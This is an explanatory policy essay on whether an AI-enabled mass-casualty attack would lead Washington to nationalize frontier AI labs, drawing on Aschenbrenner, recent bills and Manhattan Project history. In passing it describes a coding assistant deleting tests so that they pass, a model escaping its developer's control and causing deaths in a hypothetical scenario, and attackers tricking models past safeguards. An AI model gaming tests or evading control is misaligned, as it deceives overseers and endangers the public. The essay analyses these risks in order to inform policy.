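# Catastrophic AI misuse as a trigger for government takeover and a single AI project

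## What does the claim say, and what would count as nationalization?

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company or industry to the state. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether the US government will do this, or something close to it, to the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company of this sort, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a *frontier lab*. Some of these writers give the takeover a specific cause: somebody uses an AI system to kill a great many people, and the government responds by taking charge of the technology. In full, the claim is a chain of four links:

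1. Attackers kill or gravely injure very many people, with material help from AI.
2. The government takes control of the frontier labs in response.
3. Control of the labs turns into one project that does all of the country's frontier AI development.
4. That project outruns every rival and becomes dominant worldwide.

No attack of this kind has happened, so the whole chain is a forecast.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. Safeguards, police work or luck may prevent the attack. After an attack, a government may write stricter rules or halt development for a while, but leave the companies privately owned. A government that controls five labs may keep them separate. And a merged American project may have a Chinese rival close behind it. The probability of the whole chain is the product of four conditional probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier links held. Putting each at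 70%, which is generous, gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. These figures are only an illustration of how the whole chain can be unlikely even when each step is plausible.

A takeover could also happen without an attack. Fear of China might be enough, or a model so capable that officials will not leave it in private hands. The best-known forecast of a government AI project does not include an attack. An attack therefore matters as a trigger only to the extent that it makes a takeover more likely or brings it forward. If the US government were going to take over the labs in 2028 anyway, an attack in 2027 would change the date and perhaps the manner.

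### Terms

*Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, as when a gang extorts a hospital using software that a model wrote. A *mass-casualty attack* is one that kills or seriously injures very many people, and here the term covers only attacks in which AI materially helped the attackers. A group that released a pathogen it could not have made without a model's advice would qualify, but a group that only used a chatbot to translate its manifesto would not. Some cases in between will be hard to classify, and politicians may have to act before investigators settle them.

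*Misalignment* is a separate problem, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. It can happen even when nobody wants to do harm. For example, a programming assistant told to make some software pass its tests might delete the tests.

Frontier labs mostly run their best models on servers they control, so they can cut off a user or withdraw a model. They cannot do this with an *open-weight model*, because anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run it. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the American company Airbnb uses models from China's Alibaba in customer support, and that Anysphere, also American, built the main model of its coding tool Cursor on one from China's Moonshot AI. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese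 open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A government that seized every American lab would still not control the copies already on other people's machines.

*Hard nationalization* means that the state takes ownership or direct command of a lab. Congress might buy out the shareholders, or a president might put an official in charge of the research. Under *soft nationalization*, the labs stay private while the state gains authority over access, security, release or use, for example through a law that bars labs from releasing a model until a federal agency agrees. A *single project* is one organization that does all frontier AI development in a country or alliance. The United States would have one if the research teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind moved into one laboratory and nobody outside it had permission to train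 frontier models.

The last link in the chain depends on a *lead*, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. If the best Chinese lab would need nine months to build a model as good as today's best American one, the American lead is nine months. A *unipolar outcome* is a much stronger condition, in which one actor has AI capabilities that no rival can match or resist. A country with a nine-month lead has not achieved this if its rivals can still deter it with nuclear weapons. *Power concentration* means that a few people or one institution gain control that others can no longer check. It can happen inside one country without changing the balance between countries. For example, a president whose AI systems did the work of officers and civil servants would no longer depend on people who could refuse an illegal order.

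### The range of state control

Outright seizure is the most extreme of a wide range of measures, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues. From lightest to heaviest, they are roughly as follows.

1. Reporting duties: labs must tell the government what they are building. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.
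2. Testing before release: officials examine a model before the public can use it. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary form of this, with a 30-day period of early access for the government.
3. A say over release: the government can delay, restrict or forbid a launch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on November 30, 2026 that the government should have the power to block both releases and training, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Congress had passed no such law.
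4. Priority access: the state goes to the front of the queue. In a crisis the Pentagon might claim a lab's computing capacity ahead of its paying customers.
5. Equity stakes: the state holds some of the shares. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported.
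6. Command of operations: officials decide what the lab trains, who works there and who may use the result, whoever holds the shares. In 2008 federal regulators took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while private investors kept their stock.
7. Ownership: the state holds the company, or enough of it to appoint the people who run it.
8. Merger: the state, or the labs under pressure from it, combine several labs into one organization.

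The Cairo Review groups the earlier measures into three stages. The government first gains visibility through reporting and evaluation. It then gains conditional permission, including a say over risky releases and who may use a model. The last stage is operational integration, with classified development work, secure facilities and government-directed capacity. On this account, hard nationalization becomes a serious option only when these measures have disappointed the government, or after a crisis, and soft nationalization is already under way in the United States.

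Equity does not fit well in this order. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, discusses reported talks about giving the government 5% of OpenAI, and recommends that a separate public fund hold any such stake passively, with limited or no voting rights. That stake would bring in money but give the government less control than a short rule letting an agency stop a launch. Even a large shareholding may give little control, as shown by Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), its seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so holders of the publicly traded shares cannot outvote either. If the government had bought those shares, it would have gained a claim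 on profits and little else. Kalash also sees a risk that part-ownership would weaken government oversight, since a government with money in a company has a reason not to investigate it.

The Chinese government has little need to own private labs because it can control them extensively through procurement, model registration, allocation of computing power and direct administrative instructions. The Cairo Review therefore expects formal expropriation in China only if those instruments fail, and warns that a blunt takeover could drive away the researchers who make a lab valuable.

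How much government involvement counts as "nationalization" is partly a matter of choice, but the choice affects whether the claim can be tested. Kalash counts subsidies, export controls, dependence on government contracts and small equity stakes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. By that standard, the takeover had partly happened before any attack, and almost any government response to an attack would confirm the forecast. The claim is worth arguing about only if "takes control" means hard nationalization, in which the government commands or owns AI development. New reporting rules after an attack would be a real change in policy, but they would not count as taking control.

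State ownership and merger are different things, although talk of "nationalizing AI" tends to conflate them. A state can own several firms that compete with one another. China's three big telephone carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, compete for customers even though the state ultimately owns all three. State-owned companies are common there, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put their share at 54% of the market value of the 100 largest firms on Chinese exchanges. A government that bought OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise run them as rivals with separate staffs and models. A government could also direct a single joint project without owning the firms involved, which would supply the people, chips and data centers and keep their own shareholders. The claim that a takeover would lead to a single project therefore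 needs a separate argument.

### Where the idea comes from

The most influential forecast is the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, summarized his long essay in June of that year, soon after it appeared. One chapter, *IV. The Project* in Situational Awareness, contains the prediction that "some form of government AGI project" will exist by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.)

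In Aschenbrenner's scenario, models improve in shocking steps through 2025 and 2026, and scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is near and that systems far smarter than any human will follow soon after. The first terrifying demonstrations occur along the way, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons and one that hacks critical systems on its own. He also expected American labs to leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and he thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese infiltration would be a major factor in finally triggering the government project. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns somber. By 2028 at the latest, a core team of a few hundred researchers has moved to a secure site and the project is running.

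His triggers are a growing consensus, frightening demonstrations and Chinese spying, none of which is a mass-casualty attack. He did not think the government would need an AI catastrophe to step in. A demonstration that a model could help someone build a weapon may badly scare officials without anyone having died. An attack would still fit easily into his account. His model for how fast Washington can move is March 2020, when a country that had been dismissing covid shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

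He also wrote that the project need not be literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, labs and the government could set up a joint venture, and the labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into it. This would be a single project with little or no state ownership. His support for the final link is weaker. He argues that the United States will need such a project to beat authoritarian rivals and to enforce limits on superintelligence elsewhere. That is a reason to want the project to succeed, but not evidence that it would. He also says he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

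Five months later, on November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and this was the first of its ten key recommendations. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, but the measures the commission proposed are modest. Congress would authorize and fund long-term contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", which puts orders for them ahead of others in the military supply system. The commission did not ask the government to take ownership of the companies or merge them, and its motive was competition with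 China. In the range above, the proposal amounts to government contracts plus priority access.

Neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission made the four-link claim. Later writers added the attack. The Cairo Review lists a catastrophic cyber or biological incident among the conditions for hard nationalization, because it might convince leaders that leaving decisions to private companies had become intolerably risky. It also lists a near-superintelligent system, a military crisis, a geopolitical shock and a loss of official insight into what the labs are doing, so an attack is only one of several possible causes. Others want a takeover without waiting for any of these conditions. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to keep.

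In early December 2026, the leading US labs were still private in the sense that founders and investors, not the state, owned them. Aschenbrenner's forecast window for a government project runs until the end of 2028.

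## Why would an attack lead to a takeover rather than regulation or a pause?

Governments usually respond to disasters in private industry with new rules. After a plane crash, officials investigate and tighten the standards, and the airlines keep their owners. Anyone who expects an AI attack to end in a takeover has to explain why this case would be different. The explanation goes roughly like this:

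1. After the attack, everyone can see that private companies hold a means of mass killing.
2. The public demands that the government act.
3. New rules look too slow, because the next attack could come within weeks.
4. Stopping AI development is out of the question, because China would carry on.
5. So the government keeps the technology going and takes it out of private hands.

The argument that an attack would lead to a takeover also assumes that no lighter form of control would be enough. Someone could agree that the labs hold a terrible weapon, that voters are furious, that Congress is slow and that China will not wait, and still think the government should decide who may use the models and leave the companies with their owners. Writers on this subject disagree mostly about that assumption, though the other steps in the argument have problems too.

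### A means of mass killing in private hands

Some people already believe that private companies hold such a weapon. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls this a question of sovereignty and says the people must win. He would confiscate the companies without paying their owners, and he thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to do it. Part of his evidence is a bill that Anthropic drafted and took to Congress in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

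The bill's threshold for banning a product does not make smaller harms legal, so Ackerman is unfair to read it as permission to kill up to 50 people at a time. But Anthropic drafted the bill, which strongly suggests that it thinks the danger is real. The first step of the argument requires little more than that.

The strength of the case for a takeover after an attack would depend on the weapon used. Ryan Brobst, a defense analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that AI is most likely to help terrorists with guns and explosives. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with these weapons, and their attacks often fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, which AI advice could remedy. Brobst attributes the difference in deaths between the Boston Marathon bombing (five, by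 his count) and the Oklahoma City bombing (168) largely to knowledge, planning and logistics.

An AI-assisted bombing on the scale of Oklahoma City would count as a mass-casualty attack. But people built truck bombs long before chatbots existed, so voters might not see such an attack as proof that OpenAI owns a weapon of mass destruction. An engineered plague would be far more convincing. Brobst also mentions two smaller cases. Police described the January 2025 Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device, and a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a deadly attack in February 2026. The US government did not take over OpenAI after either. Both attacks were much too small to test the claim, but they suggest that a link between AI and a violent crime is not enough by itself to cause a takeover.

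The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" gives the most general argument from easy mass destruction to a stronger state. In one of its thought experiments, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, making a nuclear bomb takes only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could keep these materials away from everyone, so the few people among millions who wanted to destroy a city would be able to.

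The hypothesis is that some level of technology almost certainly brings the destruction of civilization unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states have only a limited ability to stop crimes before they happen, and the world has only a limited ability to solve problems that need every country's cooperation. The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible remedies:

- restrict technological development
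- ensure that there is no large population of actors with the usual wide range of human motives
- establish extremely effective preventive policing
- establish effective global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving in the direction the hypothesis describes and worries about the costs of relying too much on governance.

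Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports nationalization only weakly. If anybody could make a bomb from household objects, owning the laboratory that discovered the method would protect no one. The government would have to watch everybody who might build one. Taking over the producer helps only when the dangerous thing comes from a few places and is hard to copy. A closed model, which runs only on its developer's servers, meets those conditions as long as nobody steals it, but an open-weight model doesn't. Even with a closed model, the government mainly needs to control who uses it, which it can do by law.

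### Public anger and slow rules

Political scientists, most notably Thomas Birkland, have studied how policy is affected by *focusing events*, which are sudden disasters that push a problem onto the agenda. These events tend to help groups that already have a proposal and are waiting for a chance to push it. An attack would very likely lead voters to demand action, but voters rarely specify what they want done, so the response would depend a good deal on which proposals were ready.

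Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt frontier AI development, doubt that an attack would lead to regulation or a pause. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives covid and the invasion of Iraq as examples. Before the pandemic, some scientists were making viruses more lethal or more infectious in order to study them. Experts still dispute whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a remote chance should have been enough to get the riskiest research banned. As of August 2025, it continued with few restrictions. In the case of Iraq, officials who already wanted to topple its government used the September 11 attacks as an excuse to invade, although that government had little to do with the attacks.

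They also imagine what the labs might say after a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. The labs could argue that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must therefore hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model past its safeguards, they could argue that a smarter model would have detected the trick. The result would be faster private development rather than a takeover or a pause. This is a guess about how companies would argue, and nobody knows whether officials would listen. Still, a frightened government would want better defenses quickly, and the labs would be the obvious source.

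In late 2026, Washington already had many AI proposals to choose from. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) mentions heavy taxes on AI companies, a pause in frontier development and a new cabinet-level department. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. It also reports that senators including Majority Leader John Thune had drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that is closer to nationalization. According to Buntz (2026), in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, it would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable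 in stock. However, Sanders wants to share the wealth from AI rather than to prevent attacks. Most of the other proposals would give the government power over what the labs build or release, without changing who owns them.

Congress may well be too slow to respond to an attack with legislation, since it had still not passed a federal AI law by mid-October. But the executive branch has shown that it can act without Congress. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority for this, and that Anthropic could in theory have refused.

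The government went further on June 12, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide until July 1.

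So the government can get a closed model off the market very quickly without owning anything. A takeover would be slower. According to the Cairo Review, it would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. Slow lawmaking is therefore a better argument for emergency orders than for seizure. It would become an argument for seizure if the orders failed, for example because a lab defied one or the model had leaked before the company switched it off.

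### Rivalry with China

The claim that China makes stopping impossible has decent support, at least under President Trump. On May 21, 2026, he was due to sign an executive order that gave the government 90 days to review new models. Buntz reports that he canceled the signing hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks phoned to say that the delay would slow American labs in their competition with China. On June 2 he signed the voluntary 30-day version instead. If fear of China was enough to defeat a 90-day review, a halt of a year or two would be hard to achieve.

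Thousands of deaths might change this. Some members of Congress already want a halt. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A halt can also be narrow. The June order concerned who could use two models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

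Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI and have advised the US government on AI risk, expect a disaster to lead the United States and China to negotiate an AI slowdown. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predict an incident in which an AI system escapes control and people die. Their example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They expect Trump then to deal directly with Xi Jinping. They do not expect a treaty, because the Senate would have to ratify it, and Jeremie Harris admits that the technology to check whether China had stopped does not yet exist.

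This forecast concerns misalignment and does not fully apply to misuse. If an AI system killed two million people on its own, Beijing and Washington would have the same reason to fear their own models. But if terrorists used AI to kill that many people, each government might decide that its own police and controls were good enough.

A bigger difficulty with the China step is that it counts against a takeover as well as a pause if officials think a takeover would slow the labs down. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks it would. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that countries discover which ideas work through competition between firms. If the government owned all or part of the labs, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop, and politics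 would replace that process of discovery. He objects to equity stakes as much as to outright ownership, and would rather address AI's dangers through generally applicable regulations and broad taxes. Buntz quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying that foreigners would stop trusting an American AI company if the US government partly owned it, as Americans distrust China's Huawei.

Ackerman and Thierer are partly addressing different questions. Ackerman cares about who holds power and would not much mind a somewhat slower AI industry. Thierer cares about innovation and freedom, and he says less about what to do if a private company's product has just helped kill thousands of people. But a president who reasons from the race with China has to answer Thierer in particular, because the president would need to believe that a state-run effort could move about as fast as the private one.

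### Control without ownership

The weakest part of the argument that an attack would lead to a takeover is the assumption that nothing less would be enough. The government could vet the labs' customers, station inspectors at the labs and require permission for large training runs. It could start with a few of these measures and add more if they proved too weak. Owning the labs would cost far more, and it is hard to see what officials would gain from it for most security purposes.

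The Cairo Review's analysis points the same way. It lists four triggers that could push Washington into directing the labs' work, or further:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning
- a loss of visibility, as when officials learn too late about a major training run
- military dependence, once the armed forces rely on frontier models and want assured access to them
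- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

A mass-casualty attack appears only in a separate list of exceptional conditions for hard nationalization, not among the four. The Cairo Review considers an arrangement like the defense industry's more likely, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. It also expects a serious misuse incident in China to lead to tighter licensing before any seizure.

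Brobst also expects something well short of a takeover. He thinks a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make heavy-handed regulation more likely, such as direct regulation of safety filters, compulsory data collection and surveillance, export controls, and limits on distributing models. People who are much less worried about AI also expect some kind of control. Mint's *Anthropic isn't the end of man*, an opinion column that mocks fears of extinction, predicts that Washington will strictly control public access to the most powerful models because cyber operations matter so much to the national security establishment. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with AI, but argues that the remedies needed are usually more readily available and less sweeping than the alarmists think.

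Industry leaders talk about nationalization, though for reasons other than an attack. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, who thinks Silicon Valley is inviting nationalization by threatening white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory.

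Lighter control would look inadequate if the lab had ignored warnings about the attackers, or if its carelessness had let thieves steal the model. Officials would then distrust the people in charge as well as the rules, and a takeover would let them replace those people. Lighter control would also look inadequate if a second attack happened after Congress had passed strict rules in response to the first. If the lab had done everything the law required, the government would have much less reason to seize it.

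### How the details of the attack would change the response

No one can look up how governments respond to AI-assisted massacres, so the entries below are judgments, drawn from the arguments above.

| Feature of the attack | Likely response | Effect on the chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Closed US model | An order to switch the model off, identity checks on users, stricter rules for release | Higher, because there is a responsible company within reach |
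| Open-weight model | Limits on hosting and official use, tighter controls on chips and on the materials attackers need | Lower, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Lone attacker or small group | More surveillance, and a duty to report suspicious users | Little change |
| Foreign state | Retaliation, sanctions, priority access for the armed forces | Higher, because the attack is also a military crisis |
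| Biological weapon | Restrictions on biological advice from models, checks by laboratory suppliers, crash work on vaccines | Higher if the toll is very large and investigators establish the cause |
| Cyberattack | Restricted access to models that can hack, with defenders first in line | More state control over use, but less reason to disrupt labs that help with repairs |
| Clear role for AI | Pressure on the lab involved and then on the others | Higher |
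| Disputed role for AI | Hearings, investigations, narrower rules | Lower |
| Negligence by the lab | New management, or officials inside the company | Much higher |

A foreign state's involvement would matter most if many people had died. An opinion piece by a university student in The Progressive describes a Chinese state-sponsored spying operation, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, in which AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work on their own. The operation was aimed at data and did not lead to a takeover. If a foreign government used AI to shut down hospitals and thousands of patients died, the president would be dealing with something close to war, and the military would immediately want assured access to the best models.

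People would often dispute AI's role in an attack. Timothy McVeigh and his accomplice carried out the Oklahoma City bombing without AI. As Brobst notes, they learned from military training, manuals and a novel. A lab whose model had answered a bomber's questions could claim, sometimes correctly, that he would have managed without it. After a biological attack, the outbreak may look natural for weeks, and experts can disagree about its origin for years, as they have with covid. By the time an official report identified the model involved, the period when Congress would pass almost anything might be over. Politicians who already wanted a takeover might not wait for the report.

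### The same attack with two different models

Suppose four people release an engineered pathogen at an American airport, killing 3,000 people, and investigators find that the group spent months getting advice from a US lab's closed model. The lab has records of the conversations. It can close the accounts, search for other users asking similar questions, and withdraw the model the same day if the government orders it to. A takeover would at least target the organization that controls the dangerous model. Officials could decide who used it, instead of relying on a company that loses money whenever it turns a customer away. Whether they would go that far probably depends on how the lab had behaved.

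Now suppose the same four people used a Chinese open-weight model, downloaded and run on their own computers. There would be no account to close, and the only record of the conversations would be on the attackers' machines. Khawam argues that export controls can work against such models only at certain chokepoints. Beijing could order the developer to stop publishing new versions, but copies of the old one would remain on computers all over the world. Even if the US government seized OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the next morning, another group of attackers could still use the same model.

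Other measures would do more good. The government could pay for faster vaccine development, require companies that sell genetic material to check their customers, or order American cloud companies to stop running the model. Such an order wouldn't stop a terrorist from running the model on his own hardware, and it would affect a good deal of ordinary business use. Airbnb, for instance, told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

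Washington has so far been cautious about restricting Chinese models. In November 2026 the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose that they use them, and it had not restricted the Chinese developers. The two House Republicans who led the congressional investigation wanted stronger measures, though not a general ban. Yeni Safak reports that they proposed keeping Chinese models out of government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An attack would surely harden these positions.

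Getting rid of the models would be harder. The House Homeland Security Committee report compares them to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Models would also be harder for inspectors to find than cell towers.

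One reasonable argument supports taking over American labs even in this second case. The House report concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. If that is right, stricter control over who can use American models could weaken the next Chinese release, although Chinese models already downloaded would remain as capable as before. But the labs could also control access under private ownership, by checking customers' identities.

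A takeover could also make things worse by pushing some customers toward the kind of model the attackers had used. The Cairo Review warns that every increase in Washington's power over American models makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to users who want access that no official can switch off.

A takeover could still follow an attack that used a Chinese model. A government under pressure may act against a target it can reach, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of Iraq, and three companies with offices in California and London are easier to reach than files on unknown computers.

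### Laws drafted before the attack

If officials in a crisis choose from the proposals at hand, people who dislike the likely choices should draft better ones beforehand, as the piece in The Progressive argues. It asks for legislation "on the shelf", ready to pass as soon as politics allows, and for legal authority to shut down a dangerous system the moment a crisis begins. California already requires companies to report AI catastrophes within 15 days, but the author complains that no government body has the power to do anything about them.

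*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes what the preparation might involve. In one of its three scenarios, which is close to the attack in question, users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. The paper recommends that the government write a response plan for each scenario, agree in advance on the triggers that would activate it, and rehearse it in regular drills. It also recommends placing auditors inside the companies and creating an emergency unit for AI. Its ten recommendations do not include taking over a lab.

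A law of this kind would probably make a takeover less likely, because the president would have a quick and lawful alternative. Anthropic's draft bill is an example. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend a dangerous model, and no other department or official could suspend one. But if the judge hesitated, or if the attack fell outside the three kinds of risk that the bill covers, as a conventional bombing would, a president might conclude that the lawful route was useless and look for a more drastic one.

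Advance drafting can also make nationalization a readily available option. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, and treats this as an early sign of contingency planning. After an attack, the bill's supporters would already have the wording, even though it was not written with terrorists in mind.

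## What does the Manhattan Project show about state control of a technology?

The US government came closest to taking a whole technology out of private hands in the 1940s, when it held a monopoly on atomic energy. The monopoly began with the Manhattan Project, and Congress wrote it into law in 1946. People who expect a government AI project often have this history in mind, so it matters what prompted the Manhattan Project and how much the government took from anyone.

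### From Einstein's letter to the Army

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that recent work on uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that he believed the German government was supporting such research. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an Energy Department history, recounts that the economist Alexander Sachs brought the letter to the White House on October 11 and persuaded Roosevelt over breakfast the next morning that atomic energy was worth exploring. Roosevelt set up a committee. The government's first spending on the subject, in February 1940, was $6,000.

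Uranium research went slowly for almost two years. University scientists did most of it, and private foundations provided most of the money. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science effort, twice asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the research would be useful in a war. Neither report gave him any assurance of a weapon soon. Then, in July, a draft report arrived from Britain's MAUD Committee. It concluded that a bomb was feasible, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years. Gosling credits this report with turning the American effort around, because it contained specific plans by scientists whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted.

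On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible, but only on research and development. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush was to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and he needed further permission to start production. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months later. On January 19, 1942, Roosevelt returned Bush's next report with a handwritten "OK".

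The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Roosevelt made three main decisions: to set up a committee in 1939, to expand research in late 1941, and to begin a full production program under the Army Corps of Engineers in mid-1942. He thinks the third gets too little attention, since several countries had research programs during the war but only the United States went on to production. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and in September gave command of the project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on December 28. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* calls that decision almost inevitable by then because so many smaller decisions had led up to it.

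Roosevelt approved the expanded research before anyone had attacked the United States, and he approved the factories before anyone had used an atomic weapon. He acted because he feared a German bomb. Wellerstein cites Sachs's recollection that the aim in 1939 was to make sure the Nazis "don't blow us up". The best-known case of a government taking charge of a dangerous new technology was therefore triggered by a rival who might get it first, not by an attack that used the technology.

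Pearl Harbor still gave the program money and urgency. Before the attack it was underfunded and had no deadlines, but by the spring of 1942 it had plenty of money and was short of time. Without the war, Roosevelt might have kept Bush's program at the research stage for years. An AI attack could similarly bring money and urgency to a government project that fear of China had already started. The history gives less reason to think that an attack would start one from nothing.

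Roosevelt's fear of a German bomb also turned out to be mistaken. The German program had stalled in the laboratory by mid-1942, but the Allies did not find this out until late in the war. A government that took over the AI labs to beat a rival could be just as wrong about how close the rival was.

### How the project worked

The government funded and directed the project, while private companies did most of the building and ran the plants. Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, built one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. The chemical company DuPont took on the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Groves had to appeal to DuPont's patriotism to win it over, and its managers warned him that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. DuPont also still resented accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War. It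 took the job for its costs plus one dollar, promised to stay out of the bomb business afterwards, and offered the government all the patents.

The state owned the plants DuPont ran and their output, while DuPont provided engineers and managers and remained a private company. This is fairly close to the joint venture that Aschenbrenner imagines for AI. But DuPont could promise to leave the bomb business because its main business was something else, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would have little left to sell if it promised to leave frontier AI.

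In 1942 the Army took over the atomic program from Vannevar Bush's office, which was already part of the government, and left that office in charge of university research. There was no atomic industry for the Army to seize.

In May 1942 Bush's advisers were considering four ways to make the material for a bomb. They could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. In November they dropped one and sent the other three straight to full scale, skipping the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first. Groves told the scientists that even wrong decisions were better than no decisions. The drawbacks of this approach became obvious in late 1943, when the first big uranium plant started up with leaking tanks, failed welds and short circuits, and Groves had to shut part of it down.

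A fifth method came from outside the project. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy, but Philip Abelson, a scientist at the Naval Research Laboratory, went on developing a process that Bush had considered too slow in 1942. By 1944 the Army's own uranium plants were in trouble, so Groves ordered a much larger version of Abelson's plant at Oak Ridge and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running.

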